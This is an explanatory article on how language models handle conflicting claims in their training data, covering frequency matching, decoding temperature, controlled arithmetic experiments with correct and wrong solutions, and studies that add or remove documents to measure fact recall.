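# How language models resolve contradictory claims in their training data

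## What next-token training does with two conflicting statements

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. A program can generate a whole answer by repeatedly picking a token, appending it to the text and running the network again. The network gets its abilities from a training corpus, a collection of documents that today runs to trillions of tokens. Some of these documents contradict one another. Web pages repeat figures that surveyors have since corrected, biographies disagree about where somebody studied, and ten-year-old news reports name ministers who have since left office. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats errors and half-truths as an unavoidable part of any large corpus.

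When a user asks about a point on which the training documents disagree, the model might give the claim that most documents make, the one that came last in training, or the one from the source that looks most respectable, or its answer might vary. Which of these happens matters to anyone who relies on the answer, and to anyone who wants to know how much false text it would take to displace a fact that many documents already state. The training objective is a good place to start because it yields a definite prediction before anyone runs an experiment.

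### Stages of training, and two kinds of conflict

Training proceeds in stages, each starting from the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) that the previous one produced. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a current example. The first stage, pretraining, supplies most of a model's knowledge by training the network to predict the next token of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. Four of the six models were pretrained on the same 22 trillion tokens. Mid-training keeps the same objective but uses much less text, which is more carefully curated. The largest model's mid-training used about 1.9 trillion tokens. Post-training then shapes behaviour, partly through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce demonstrations, and partly through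 reinforcement learning, in which a verifier scores the model's attempts and the updates favour the successful ones.

A base model is a model that has had no post-training. Pretraining a large one for every experiment would cost too much, so researchers often continue next-token training on an already trained model, using new documents. This is called continued pretraining. Fine-tuning is a looser term for any later training on a narrower dataset, such as questions paired with answers.

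This section concerns conflicts between documents in the training data. A more heavily studied kind of conflict is between the prompt and the model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state from its weights with no document in the prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts that open with a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then ask for the capital of Poland. Larger models tended to give the memorized city more often, but wording also had a large effect. In Qwen3-14B, switching from a question-and-answer format to a sentence that begins "Of course" changed the rate of memorized answers by 95 percentage points.

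When one of two conflicting claims is in the prompt, anyone can read it or delete it. When two training documents disagree, the same training process puts both claims into the same weights, and the prompt may contain neither. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) uses the term "intra-memory knowledge conflict" for cases where a model answers similar questions differently, chiefly because its training data were inconsistent.

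### Sixty documents against forty

Suppose a corpus has 100 documents on some question, of which 60 give answer A and 40 give answer B. The text before the answer is identical in all of them, so it doesn't help predict which answer follows. Let q be the probability that the model puts on A, and 1 − q the probability that it puts on B.

Next-token training scores each prediction by its cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. A confident wrong one costs a great deal, with no upper limit as the probability approaches zero. Averaged over the 100 documents, the loss is

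L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

The slope of the loss is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), which equals zero when 0.6(1 − q) = 0.4q, or q = 0.6. The curve bends upwards everywhere between 0 and 1, so there is no other minimum. The loss is 0.673 at q = 0.6, 0.693 at an even split, 0.984 at q = 0.9 and 1.848 at q = 0.99. Near-certainty in the majority answer raises the loss to more than two and a half times the minimum because 40 documents give the other answer.

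This outcome is frequency matching, in which each competing answer gets a probability equal to its share of the training text on the question. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, gives the general form. Cross-entropy loss is the sum of the data's entropy, the unpredictability that no model can remove (0.673 in the example), and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between the model's probabilities and the observed frequencies. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two match. Thrampoulidis also shows that, for a simplified linear model and under conditions on the data, gradient descent drives the difference between the raw scores of two observed continuations towards the logarithm of their odds, which here is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

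Kalai and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a more intuitive argument. If scaling a model's high-probability outputs up or down by some factor would lower the loss, further training could easily improve the model, and a network flexible enough to learn the rescaling should learn it. The architecture may still distort the proportions. In *LLM Biases*, Han, Hu and Zhang (2026) analysed recommendation systems that use transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and found theoretical reasons why small differences in frequency could grow into disproportionate exposure for items that were already popular.

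Real documents also phrase the same claim in many ways, which the toy example ignores. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers per question from each model, grouped them by meaning and checked whether the share of the largest group matched how often that answer was correct. It nearly always did for base models that answered directly, without reasoning first, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. This gives some support to frequency matching, since the proposed mechanism is the same pressure to remove easy errors. But the study measured correctness and did not count how many training documents gave each alternative, so it does not confirm the 60/40 prediction.

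The software that runs the model still has to turn probabilities into an answer. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it returns A every time whether the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, 0.51 and 0.49, or 0.99 and 0.01. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so at 0.6 and 0.4 it returns B about 40% of the time. A setting called temperature (T) adjusts sampling by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Temperatures between 0 and 1 give results between those of greedy decoding and ordinary sampling; a temperature of 0.5, for example, turns 0.6 into about 0.69. The same weights may therefore produce only the majority claim under one setting and a mix of both claims under another. Experiments that report only greedy answers cannot show how much more likely the model found one claim than the other.

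Post-training can also move a model's probabilities away from the proportions in its corpus, because reinforcement learning optimizes a reward rather than matching those proportions. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so after it. Nakkiran and colleagues found that, among three Mistral-7B models, the version with supervised fine-tuning stayed better calibrated than one that had also gone through preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, raised accuracy by 3.7 percent on average and calibration error by 13.1 percent. With the formatting that chat products add, the increase in calibration error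 was 15.8 percent. Frequency matching is therefore mainly a prediction about base models. A chat assistant whose pretraining data split 60/40 might well put 90 percent on A.

### When the text contains a cue

The same 100 documents can also be divided by origin. Of 50 newspaper articles, 45 give A and 5 give B. Of 50 forum posts, 15 give A and 35 give B. The totals are still 60 and 40, but a document's style is now a cue, a feature that helps predict which claim it will make. A model that ignores style can reach an average loss of 0.673 at best. A model that gives A a probability of 0.9 after newspaper prose and 0.3 after forum prose has an average loss of 0.468. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the model towards learning both patterns.

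The derivation is the earlier one applied twice. In Thrampoulidis's analysis, each distinct string of preceding tokens is a separate context with its own best probabilities. A large network generalizes across similar strings, so newspaper prose as a whole can come to act like a single context.

The model's answer then depends on how the question is worded. If the question reads like the opening of a news report, the model answers A nine times in ten under sampling and always under greedy decoding. If the same question is written in lower case with a forum's abbreviations, the model answers B seven times in ten under sampling and always under greedy decoding. Two people who word the question differently could therefore reach opposite conclusions about what the model has learned.

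The training loss measures how well the model predicts what a newspaper will print, not whether A is true, even though the model's agreement with newspapers can look like trust. If the forums mostly stated A and the newspapers mostly stated B, the same training procedure would produce a model that agrees with the forums on A, with no change in the facts.

A person who cannot check a claim is in a similar position, and may trust sources with a good record. But a person can ask why a source has been right, whereas training depends only on the correlation between style and claim. If polished prose has tended to carry claims that the rest of the corpus supports, the model may assign a higher probability to a false statement because it is in polished prose. The derivation cannot show whether such associations carry over to questions where the corpus had no such pattern, so this has to be tested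 by experiment.

### The height of Mount Bartle Frere

Mount Bartle Frere, the highest mountain in Queensland, Australia, had a published height of 1,622 metres. In July 2016, surveyors fixed a steel bolt in the rock of the south peak and measured its height by GPS. The Queensland Department of Resources' *Survey Control Mark Report* (2024) gives 1,611.204 metres. More than eight years after the survey, some government websites still gave the old figure, so a web corpus from that period contained both.

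Around the start of 2025, OpenAI's tools let users inspect the probabilities behind an answer. Given the words "The height of Mount Bartle Frere, in metres, is", GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a late member of the GPT-3 line, produced "1," and then assigned a probability of 75.29 percent to 611, 23.68 percent to 622, and 0.13 percent to the next candidate, 613. Greedy decoding therefore gave the new height, 1,611 metres, and sampling would have given the old one, 1,622 metres, nearly a quarter of the time.

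GPT-4o, a newer model, assigned a probability of 99.3 percent to 611 and 0.7 percent to 622, and of 500 sampled answers, 494 gave 611 and 6 gave 622. When a tester added an irrelevant sentence before the question saying that the user had $1,622 in the bank, 622 rose to 67.9 percent and 611 fell to 32.1 percent. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 1,611 even with the bank balance in the prompt, but it gave 1,622 when asked for a table of Australian states with their areas and highest elevations. Perhaps most tables of that sort contained the old figure, so the format acted as a cue, but that is a guess.

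These are early observations of old models, and they cover only one mountain. We don't know how many training documents gave each height, so we can't compare the 75 and 24 percent with how often each height appeared in the data. All three models had also been post-trained. The bank balance prompt mixes the two kinds of conflict, since it contains one of the rival numbers. Still, both heights had clearly survived training in the same weights, and in GPT-4o an unrelated number was enough to make the less likely height the more likely one.

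### Four candidate rules and two measures

Frequency matching is the ideal end point when the text gives no cues about which statement will follow and training reaches the minimum loss for the whole corpus. Actual training may end somewhere else, and four rules might describe where.

Under the majority rule, the model gives whichever claim appears in more documents. Frequency matching produces this behavior under greedy decoding. If this rule holds, the answer flips when one claim's share of the documents crosses one half, and the documents' order and origin don't matter.

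Under the latest-exposure rule, a model favours the claim that came last in training. That claim may not be the most recently published, since a 2016 survey report can come before a 2005 web page in the training run. The training objective gives the rule some support, because each update is based only on the loss for the current batch. If a stage of continued pretraining contains B and never A, the loss for that stage is lowest when the model gives B probability 1, however many earlier documents gave A. If the rule holds, a small late batch can override a large early one, and reversing the order reverses the answer.

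If models favor claims from sources that look reliable, a model should prefer the claim in a well-written or official document even when more documents contradict it. It should also be less likely to favor the same claim when it appears on a page that looks less reliable. Mount Bartle Frere would be an awkward test because there are government pages supporting both claims.

The remaining possibility is that the model hedges, mentioning the disagreement instead of stating one claim flatly. OpenAI's o1 did this when it gave 1,622 metres and added that some sources have 1,611. If models follow this rule, they should express doubt wherever their training documents conflict. A 60/40 split across samples is not enough to show hedging, because each answer may still state one claim without expressing doubt.

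Testing any of these rules requires measuring the amount of contrary text. An attested fact is one that many training documents already state, and counter-text is training text that asserts an incompatible claim. Corpus share is counter-text as a fraction of all training text, and claim share is counter-text as a fraction of the training text about that one claim.

Corpus share and claim share can differ by many orders of magnitude. Suppose the 40 documents for B are 500 tokens each, or 20,000 tokens in total, in a corpus of 22 trillion tokens like the one used for four of the *K2-Horizon* models. Their corpus share is about 0.9 parts per billion. If the only other text on the question is 60 documents of the same length giving A, the claim share of the 40 documents is 40 percent, and frequency matching predicts B 40 percent of the time. If A is instead a famous fact stated in a million such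 documents, in a corpus of the same total size, the corpus share of the 40 documents is unchanged, but their claim share and the predicted rate of B both fall to about 0.004 percent.

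## Right and wrong solutions in equal number: what models trained from scratch prefer

If a corpus states two answers equally often and nothing in the text indicates which will come next, a model that matches frequencies gives each a probability of one half. A model that consistently gives the correct answer more than half must be responding to something other than the counts. Such a preference is hard to study in web text because nobody knows exactly how many documents make each claim. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) generated whole corpora by program and trained models on them from scratch, meaning from random weights. The counts were therefore exact, and the models had no earlier knowledge that could favour the truth. The latest version of the paper heavily revises the work because the original measure of preference gives a high score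 even to a model with no preference.

### Two solutions to each problem

The main corpus has 5,000 problems in multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one, in the same format. For example, if the problem is to expand and simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, the correct solution first expands the product to 6x + 15 and then reaches 2x + 15, while the wrong one might have the same first step but end with 2x + 11.

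That 2x + 11 is a random error. The generator put a plausible wrong value into one step, and a reader couldn't predict which value from the problem. In a second version of the corpus the errors are coherent, which means that one false rule produces all the wrong answers to problems of a given type, so anyone who knew the rule could predict them. For brackets, the false rule is to multiply only the first term, so 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5 and the final answer is 2x + 5.

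The four main models are similar in design to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and have 3.5, 12, 26 and 86 million parameters (adjustable weights). Even the largest is smaller than the smallest GPT-2. The four models process text one character at a time. Krestnikov trained them for 5,000 steps and repeated most conditions with four seeds (random starting points).

Researchers had used arithmetic in this way before. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) describes a four-layer transformer trained on equations from simulated sources, some more truthful than others. When the data included a group of truthful sources, the model gave the true answer a higher probability after a more truthful source. Krestnikov's problems have no named source, so a model can't use this cue to tell which solution will follow.

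### The compression hypothesis

Krestnikov started from the idea that models favour whatever is easiest to compress. Cross-entropy loss measures how much space the text would take if someone used the model's predictions to encode it, so lowering the loss is the same as finding a shorter code. The correct rules of algebra are short and cover every problem, whereas a learner has to memorize 5,000 random errors one at a time. A coherent false rule is about as short as the true one. On this account, a model should prefer correct answers to random errors but show no preference between correct answers and coherent errors.

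The hypothesis also applies to cases in between, where there are several false rules and the generator picks one at random for each problem. Each rule is short, but the code must also record which rule applies to which problem. With N rules this takes log₂ N bits per problem, so two rules add 5,000 bits over the corpus and ten add about 16,600. The truth should therefore regain an advantage as soon as there is a second false rule.

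The loss function itself gives less support to this than it may seem. Let a model put probability q on the correct solution and divide the rest evenly among N wrong ones that are equally common. If half the text is correct, its average loss is

L(q) = −½ ln q − ½ ln((1 − q)/N) = −½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q) + ½ ln N.

The last term measures the uncertainty about which error will appear. It doesn't contain q, so the minimum is at q = 0.5 whether there is one possible error or a thousand. The corpus takes more bits to encode when errors are unpredictable, but a model that fitted it perfectly would still give the correct answer a probability of exactly one half. If a real model gives it more, the reason must be how training falls short of the perfect fit. Perhaps the model finds the correct rule early and is slow to memorize the exceptions.

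### How to measure a preference

Pair accuracy is the percentage of problems for which a model assigns a higher probability to a correct solution than to a wrong one. When errors are coherent, each problem has only one wrong solution, so a model with no preference should score about 50%.

When errors are random, pair accuracy does not show how much probability a model gives to correct solutions. Suppose a problem has eight possible wrong solutions, all equally likely. A frequency-matching model gives 0.5 to the correct solution and 0.0625 to each wrong one. The correct solution is eight times as probable as any single wrong one, so pair accuracy is 100%, even though the model gives half its probability to errors. A model that gave only 0.2 to the correct solution and 0.1 to each wrong one would also score 100%, despite giving four fifths of its probability to errors.

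*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described a related problem with multiple-choice tests. A model may divide its probability between "computer" and "PC", which mean the same thing, so the listed option gets a lower probability than it should and a right answer could lose. In Krestnikov's random-error corpus, the split instead lowers the probability of each wrong answer.

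The remedy is to add up all the wrong solutions before comparing. If c is the correct solution and w₁ to w_N are all the wrong ones the generator could have produced for that problem, the aggregate share is

S = P(c) / [P(c) + P(w₁) + … + P(w_N)].

For the frequency-matching model, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 8 × 0.0625) = 0.5, as expected. For the model that mostly expects errors, it is 0.2 / (0.2 + 8 × 0.1) = 0.2. The calculation leaves out probability that goes to any other text. If a model puts 0.36 on the correct solution, 0.03125 on each of the eight wrong ones and the remaining 0.39 elsewhere, the share is 0.36 / 0.61, or 59%.

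### Results at equal frequency

In the main result, at 86 million parameters and with random errors, Krestnikov measured an aggregate share of 59.0% for the correct answer, where 50% is neutral. Pair accuracy was 87.4%. The preference is real but much smaller than pair accuracy suggested, at 9 points above neutral instead of 37. A pure frequency matcher would give the same 59-to-41 split if the corpus had about 1.4 correct solutions for every wrong one.

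The preference disappeared when the errors were coherent. Among pairs of equal length, models preferred the correct solution between 46.7% and 49.3% of the time. Length matters because each extra character can lower a solution's probability, and the false solutions were about half a character shorter on average.

Results for the smaller models are harder to interpret. Krestnikov reports the gap between pair accuracy and aggregate share at each size. Subtracting it from the pair accuracies of the original runs gives shares of roughly 12%, 22% and 36% for the models with 3.5, 12 and 26 million parameters. These low shares more likely reflect an inability to do the sums than a strong preference for wrong answers. A model that has learned only that some number belongs in a certain place will spread its probability over many numbers, only one of which is correct. Krestnikov acknowledges that the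 measure is biased downwards and claims the effect only from 86 million parameters up. The bias makes the 59% more credible, since the figure would be higher without it. The effect also replicated in models of 1.12 to 3.08 billion parameters, though these had trained for less than half of one pass through their data.

Krestnikov also had the models write out solutions to 500 problems with greedy decoding. At 86 million parameters, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% correctly and those trained with coherent errors 35.6%. For the smallest models, the figures were 30.5% and 20.8%. Greedy decoding has the same weakness as pair accuracy, so these results don't independently confirm the pair-accuracy results. When the wrong answers are divided among many forms, the correct one can be the most likely even if the model has no preference for correctness.

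Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, took the structure of a real database of facts, replaced its people and places with fictional names, and had simulated experts write paragraphs about them. Each expert got some facts right and made independent errors on the rest. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the paragraphs of 100 experts, each correct on only 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. When the researchers sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts.

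This is close to what frequency matching predicts. A true claim that makes up 20% of the text gets about 20% of the probability, and it still ranks first because the other 80% is spread over many different falsehoods. The greedy answers are more accurate than the sources only because the sources' errors differ. Abreu and colleagues note that people who know little about a topic often share the same misconception, and a majority vote can't remove an error that most voters make.

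### When the wrong answer is predictable

Frequency matching can't explain the 9 points, so Krestnikov looked for another explanation. One experiment again used several false rules, but this time the model could learn from the problem which false answer would appear. The share of the correct answer then fell below 50%.

The direction of the change fits the compression hypothesis, because a predictable error takes fewer bits to encode. The size of the fall fits less well. The hypothesis predicts no preference once the false answers are as easy to predict as the true ones, yet the models preferred the false ones. Frequency matching predicts 50% throughout, and Krestnikov has not found the cause of the shortfall. The corpora in the comparison also differed in other respects, so the change can't be attributed to predictability alone, and the latest version of the paper treats compression as one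 interpretation of the result.

### When false text outnumbers true text

In real disputes, one side usually outnumbers the other. Krestnikov tested unequal numbers of coherent errors in the smallest model (3.5 million parameters), using a different corpus in which each problem appears only once, solved either correctly or wrongly. The model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the text was false, in 85% when 70% was false, and in 90% when 80% was false. Pair accuracy is a valid measure here because each problem has only one false solution.

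The 72% figure is the share of comparisons the false solution won, not the probability the model gave it, so it doesn't show that the model amplified the 60% majority in its training text. A model that matched training frequencies perfectly would give the false solution a probability of 0.6 and the true one 0.4 on every problem, and the false solution would win every comparison. A rate of 72% means that the model's probabilities varied from problem to problem and often favoured the minority solution. The runs do show that a modest majority was enough for the false system to win most comparisons, with no sign that being true protected the minority.

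For random errors, Krestnikov kept one correct solution per problem and varied the number of wrong ones, using the 86-million-parameter model with two seeds. The neutral value is one third with two wrong solutions and one fifth with four.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Neutral value | Share of the correct answer | Share where solutions are equally long | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
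| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% | 79.4% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% | 76.3% |

The figure in the first row is slightly below the 59.0% reported earlier because that row includes problems whose solutions match text from other problems. Krestnikov had to include them because excluding them would have left the other two rows empty.

The correct answer loses probability as errors become more common, but less than expected from the counts. Its lead over the neutral value grows from 6.3 points to 11.6 and then 16.1. Among solutions of equal length, the lead grows less, from 7.3 to 7.6 to 11.4. In odds for the full set, one correct text counts as much as about 1.3, 1.6 and 2.3 wrong ones. Pair accuracy falls over the same three rows, so a reader with only that measure would conclude that the preference was weakening.

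With four wrong solutions for each correct one, wrong answers together get nearly 64% of the probability, so a user who sampled answers would mostly see wrong ones. But the table lists about eight possible errors per problem on average, so each wrong answer averages only about 8%, and the correct one will often still be the most likely single answer.

### The claims that Krestnikov withdrew

An earlier version of the paper presented the experiment with several false rules as its most revealing result. Pair accuracy jumped from 46.6% with one false rule to 77.6% with two, and reached 88.3% with ten. Krestnikov took the jump as strong evidence for compression, reasoning that a second rule had made the false system harder to encode and so restored the preference for truth.

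Splitting the wrong answers among several rules explains the result without any preference for correct answers. With two false rules, each wrong answer appears in about a quarter of the text on its problem type, while the correct answer appears in half. With ten, each wrong answer appears in about a twentieth. A model that always chose the more frequent answer would choose correctly in every comparison once there were two false rules, and the real model's 77.6% is well below that. The paper's latest version reports these runs, and others that varied the description length of the false system, as negative controls and no longer as evidence for a mechanism.

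Other claims also did not hold up without the old measure. The earlier abstract said the preference for correct answers grew from 65% to 85% with model size, but those figures were pair accuracies, and the aggregate share doesn't establish any preference below 86 million parameters. The earlier version also said the preference persisted when only 10% of the text was correct, with the correct answer winning 67% of pairs, but a re-evaluation lowered this to 59.9%. Krestnikov now adds that even a score above 50% is not evidence of a preference when the errors take many forms.

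Krestnikov also ran tests that followed each solution with a check, such as substituting the answer back into the equation. Correct solutions always pass, but a false rule leaves a discrepancy that changes from problem to problem, which should make it harder to compress. Pair accuracy rose to 70.9% in the smallest model but only to 60.5% in the largest. It could decline with size in this way even if the preference stayed the same, because the gap between the two measures shrinks as models grow. The earlier version suggested instead that bigger models absorb consistent falsehoods more easily, a reading since abandoned. Krestnikov never measured the aggregate share for these tests, so they leave open whether checkable consequences protect a true claim.

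### Replacing names in Wikipedia

Arithmetic is an unusual kind of text, so Krestnikov repeated the comparison with 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. Software replaced the names and other entities in each paragraph with others of the same type. Under random substitution, any country could replace "France". Under coherent substitution, each entity always had the same replacement, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Half of the training text was original and half was altered.

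The first analysis seemed to reproduce the arithmetic result. The models favored the original paragraph over a randomly altered one in 70 to 72% of pairs, and over a coherently altered one in 46 to 49%. But each random alteration is one of an enormous number of possible ones, so a model that only matched frequencies in its training data would favor the original in almost 100% of the random pairs. The 70% is therefore not evidence that the models preferred the truth. If anything, it shows how poorly that neutral prediction describes small models on ordinary prose.

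Krestnikov tried to fix the test by using paragraphs with only one replaceable name, so that all the alternatives could be listed (2,764 on average). As a check, Krestnikov ran the same measurement on models trained only on unaltered paragraphs. These should have put nearly all their probability on the true name, but they scored between 1.7% and 5.6%, because the tiny probabilities of thousands of alternatives added up to far more than the probability of the correct name. Models trained with random substitutions scored about as low, between 1.6% and 4.0%, so the results don't show what those models prefer.

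The coherent half of the test is still valid, since it has only one false version of each paragraph. On single-name paragraphs of matching length, the true version got 52.4% on average over eight runs, very close to the neutral value. This result rests on only 25 paragraphs, but it agrees with the pair accuracies. The models showed roughly equal preference for the original and for a version that systematically replaced France with Japan.

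### From small arithmetic models to large ones

An 86-million-parameter model is tiny by current standards, but there is some evidence on how well small models predict the behavior of larger ones. *DataDecide* (2025) compared models trained on 25 corpora and found that the rankings at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better of two corpora at 1 billion about 80% of the time. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that small models often predict how changes in data affect large ones, except when they are about 370 times smaller. At that ratio, an 86-million-parameter model would become a poor guide to models of around 32 billion parameters. Neither study tested contradictory claims, so this is only a rough indication. Krestnikov also trained a 490-million-parameter model on the arithmetic problems mixed into educational web text, but reports only pair accuracy for it and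 treats the result as descriptive.

The subject matter may limit the results more than the size does. In arithmetic, a correct rule covers every problem, so each correct solution helps the model predict the others. No such rule gives the height of a mountain. A model can't derive 1,611 metres from the heights of other mountains, and the figure is no easier to compress than 1,622. Other documents may support a fact indirectly, as a rainfall map or a train timetable supports the location of a city, and a false claim would then conflict with them. An isolated fact has little of this support. There seems to be no reason to expect it to have the advantage that correct algebra had over random errors, and Krestnikov's attempt to measure such an advantage for names in Wikipedia failed.

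The effect of splitting should carry over more easily, because it follows from frequency matching and needs no rule. Suppose 40 documents give the correct height of a mountain and 60 give a wrong one. If the 60 all repeat the same figure, a frequency-matching model gives that figure 60% of the probability, and greedy decoding returns it. If they give 20 different figures, three documents each, every wrong figure gets 3%, and greedy decoding returns the correct height. With sampling, the user gets a wrong height 60% of the time in both cases.

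## Adding and removing documents about a fact in a real training corpus

A model has to learn an isolated fact, such as a mountain's height, from documents that state it. How firmly it learns the fact presumably depends on the number of these documents. Researchers can set that number when they generate the corpus, but in web text they have to find the documents before they can count them, usually by searching for those that contain both names in the fact. Most studies then compare the counts with a model's answers, though a few have changed the documents and retrained the model.

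### Document counts and recall

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, matched names in several public corpora to database entries and counted the documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents mentioning both Dante and Florence. They then compared these counts with models' answers. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents contained both names, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. Human annotators who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts were not simply harder.

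The same pattern appears early in training. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested saved versions (checkpoints) of OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's document count and the probability of correct recall was 0.95 after 30,000 training steps and 0.93 after 400,000 steps, or about 1.7 trillion tokens. Accuracy in English reached about 80% by step 50,000 and hardly rose after that.

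These correlations describe recall rates, and single facts are much harder to predict. For each language, Liu and colleagues looked for the document count that best separated recalled facts from the others. In English this threshold was 108 documents, and using it to predict recall was right for 82% of facts. But the model recalled about 80% of English facts, so always predicting success would have done nearly as well. In Arabic the best threshold was 3,485 documents, but the model recalled 209 facts that had fewer. Liu and colleagues attribute such cases mainly to transfer from English, where the same facts were common. Counting documents in only one language can therefore miss much of a fact's support.

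Model size also matters. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for scholarly references on 24 topics and scored how accurate the references were, from 0 to 1. They fitted the scores with

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. The two variables explained 60% of the variance across 16 models. Because of the logarithms, going from 100 works to 1,000 has the same effect inside the brackets as going from 100,000 to a million. In a simpler straight-line fit, each tenfold increase in works added about 0.08 to the score. S is a crude stand-in for the number of documents per fact, though, since a topic with more literature also has more separate facts to remember.

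Even accurate counts of the passages about a fact don't perfectly predict whether a model will recall it. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to a billion parameters on a copy of Wikipedia in which software had labelled mentions of people, places and other entities, including indirect mentions such as "the team". Of several measures, the number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer best predicted recall. But between checkpoints, the largest model forgot 5.2% of the facts with more than 1,000 such passages and learned 8% of those with ten or fewer.

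### Taking documents out and putting them in

Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether the documents were the cause. They sampled trivia questions with different document counts and deleted from a web corpus every document that contained both the name in a sampled question and the name in its answer. They then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model from scratch on the remaining documents. For questions that originally had many documents, it did much worse than the same model trained on the full corpus, while both models did badly on questions that had few. This is good evidence of causation, but deleting about 30% of the corpus is a crude way to study individual facts.

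Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made smaller changes. They used the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, whose training documents are public in their original order. They picked facts that a model first answered correctly at a given checkpoint and kept answering correctly at later ones. Then they searched the stretch of training data just before that checkpoint for documents containing both names in the fact, such as "Paris" and "France". They replaced these with unrelated documents, nearly always of exactly the same length, and repeated that stretch of training from the previous checkpoint, which took 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger. They ran each version five times because even identical data gave slightly different results.

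Replacing the documents with both names, which were 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents in the stretch, lowered recall. Accuracy on the targeted facts was still 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer to that type of question. To suppress learning completely, the researchers had to replace every document that mentioned either name, which was 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts barely changed.

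For the reverse test, they chose facts that the model normally learned one checkpoint later and moved the documents containing both names from the later stretch of training to the earlier one. Accuracy rose in every case but never reached 100%, although the original model got all of these facts right at the next checkpoint.

Many exam questions can't be reduced to a pair of names, so for three multiple-choice tests Nadkarni and colleagues instead used BM25, a standard search method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. They swapped the 1,000 best matches for each question.

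| Model and test | Learned questions, original data | Relevant documents removed | Not yet learned questions, original data | Relevant documents added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 21.3% | 29.1% |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 20.4% | 47.1% |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 14.9% | 34.5% |
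| 7B, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 11.9% | 59.4% |

Always choosing the most common answer letter would score between 25% and 28%. After the removals, every score was still well above that baseline, so removing relevant documents didn't always prevent learning. Adding them didn't guarantee learning either, since the smaller model then scored barely above the baseline on MMLU and below it on OpenBookQA.

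Part of the reason may be that the search found the wrong documents. The researchers had GPT-5 read a sample of the matches, and it classified between 9.8% and 61.3% as containing enough to answer the question, depending on the test and the search method. The weights also still reflected documents from earlier in training, and a model may infer a fact from several documents even if none of them states it. All the changes fell within the first 3,150 steps of training, when the facts were new to the model. A fact that appears throughout a full training run could well be harder to dislodge, but these experiments didn't test that.

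### Two names on one page

Nearly all of these counts are of co-occurrences, meaning documents or passages that contain both names, regardless of what the text says about them. When Kandpal and colleagues read 300 documents that their method had matched to trivia questions, 33% contained enough information to give the answer and another 27% contained something relevant. A fact with 10,000 matching documents might therefore have only about 3,300 that state it. This would hardly matter if the proportion were the same for every pair of names, because the ranking of facts would stay the same.

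Co-occurrence can favour an answer that no document gives. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, use Barack Obama as an example. Obama was born in Honolulu but made his career in Chicago, the place most often mentioned with him. A model that relied on co-occurrence would answer that he was born in Chicago, even if every document on the question gave Honolulu as his birthplace.

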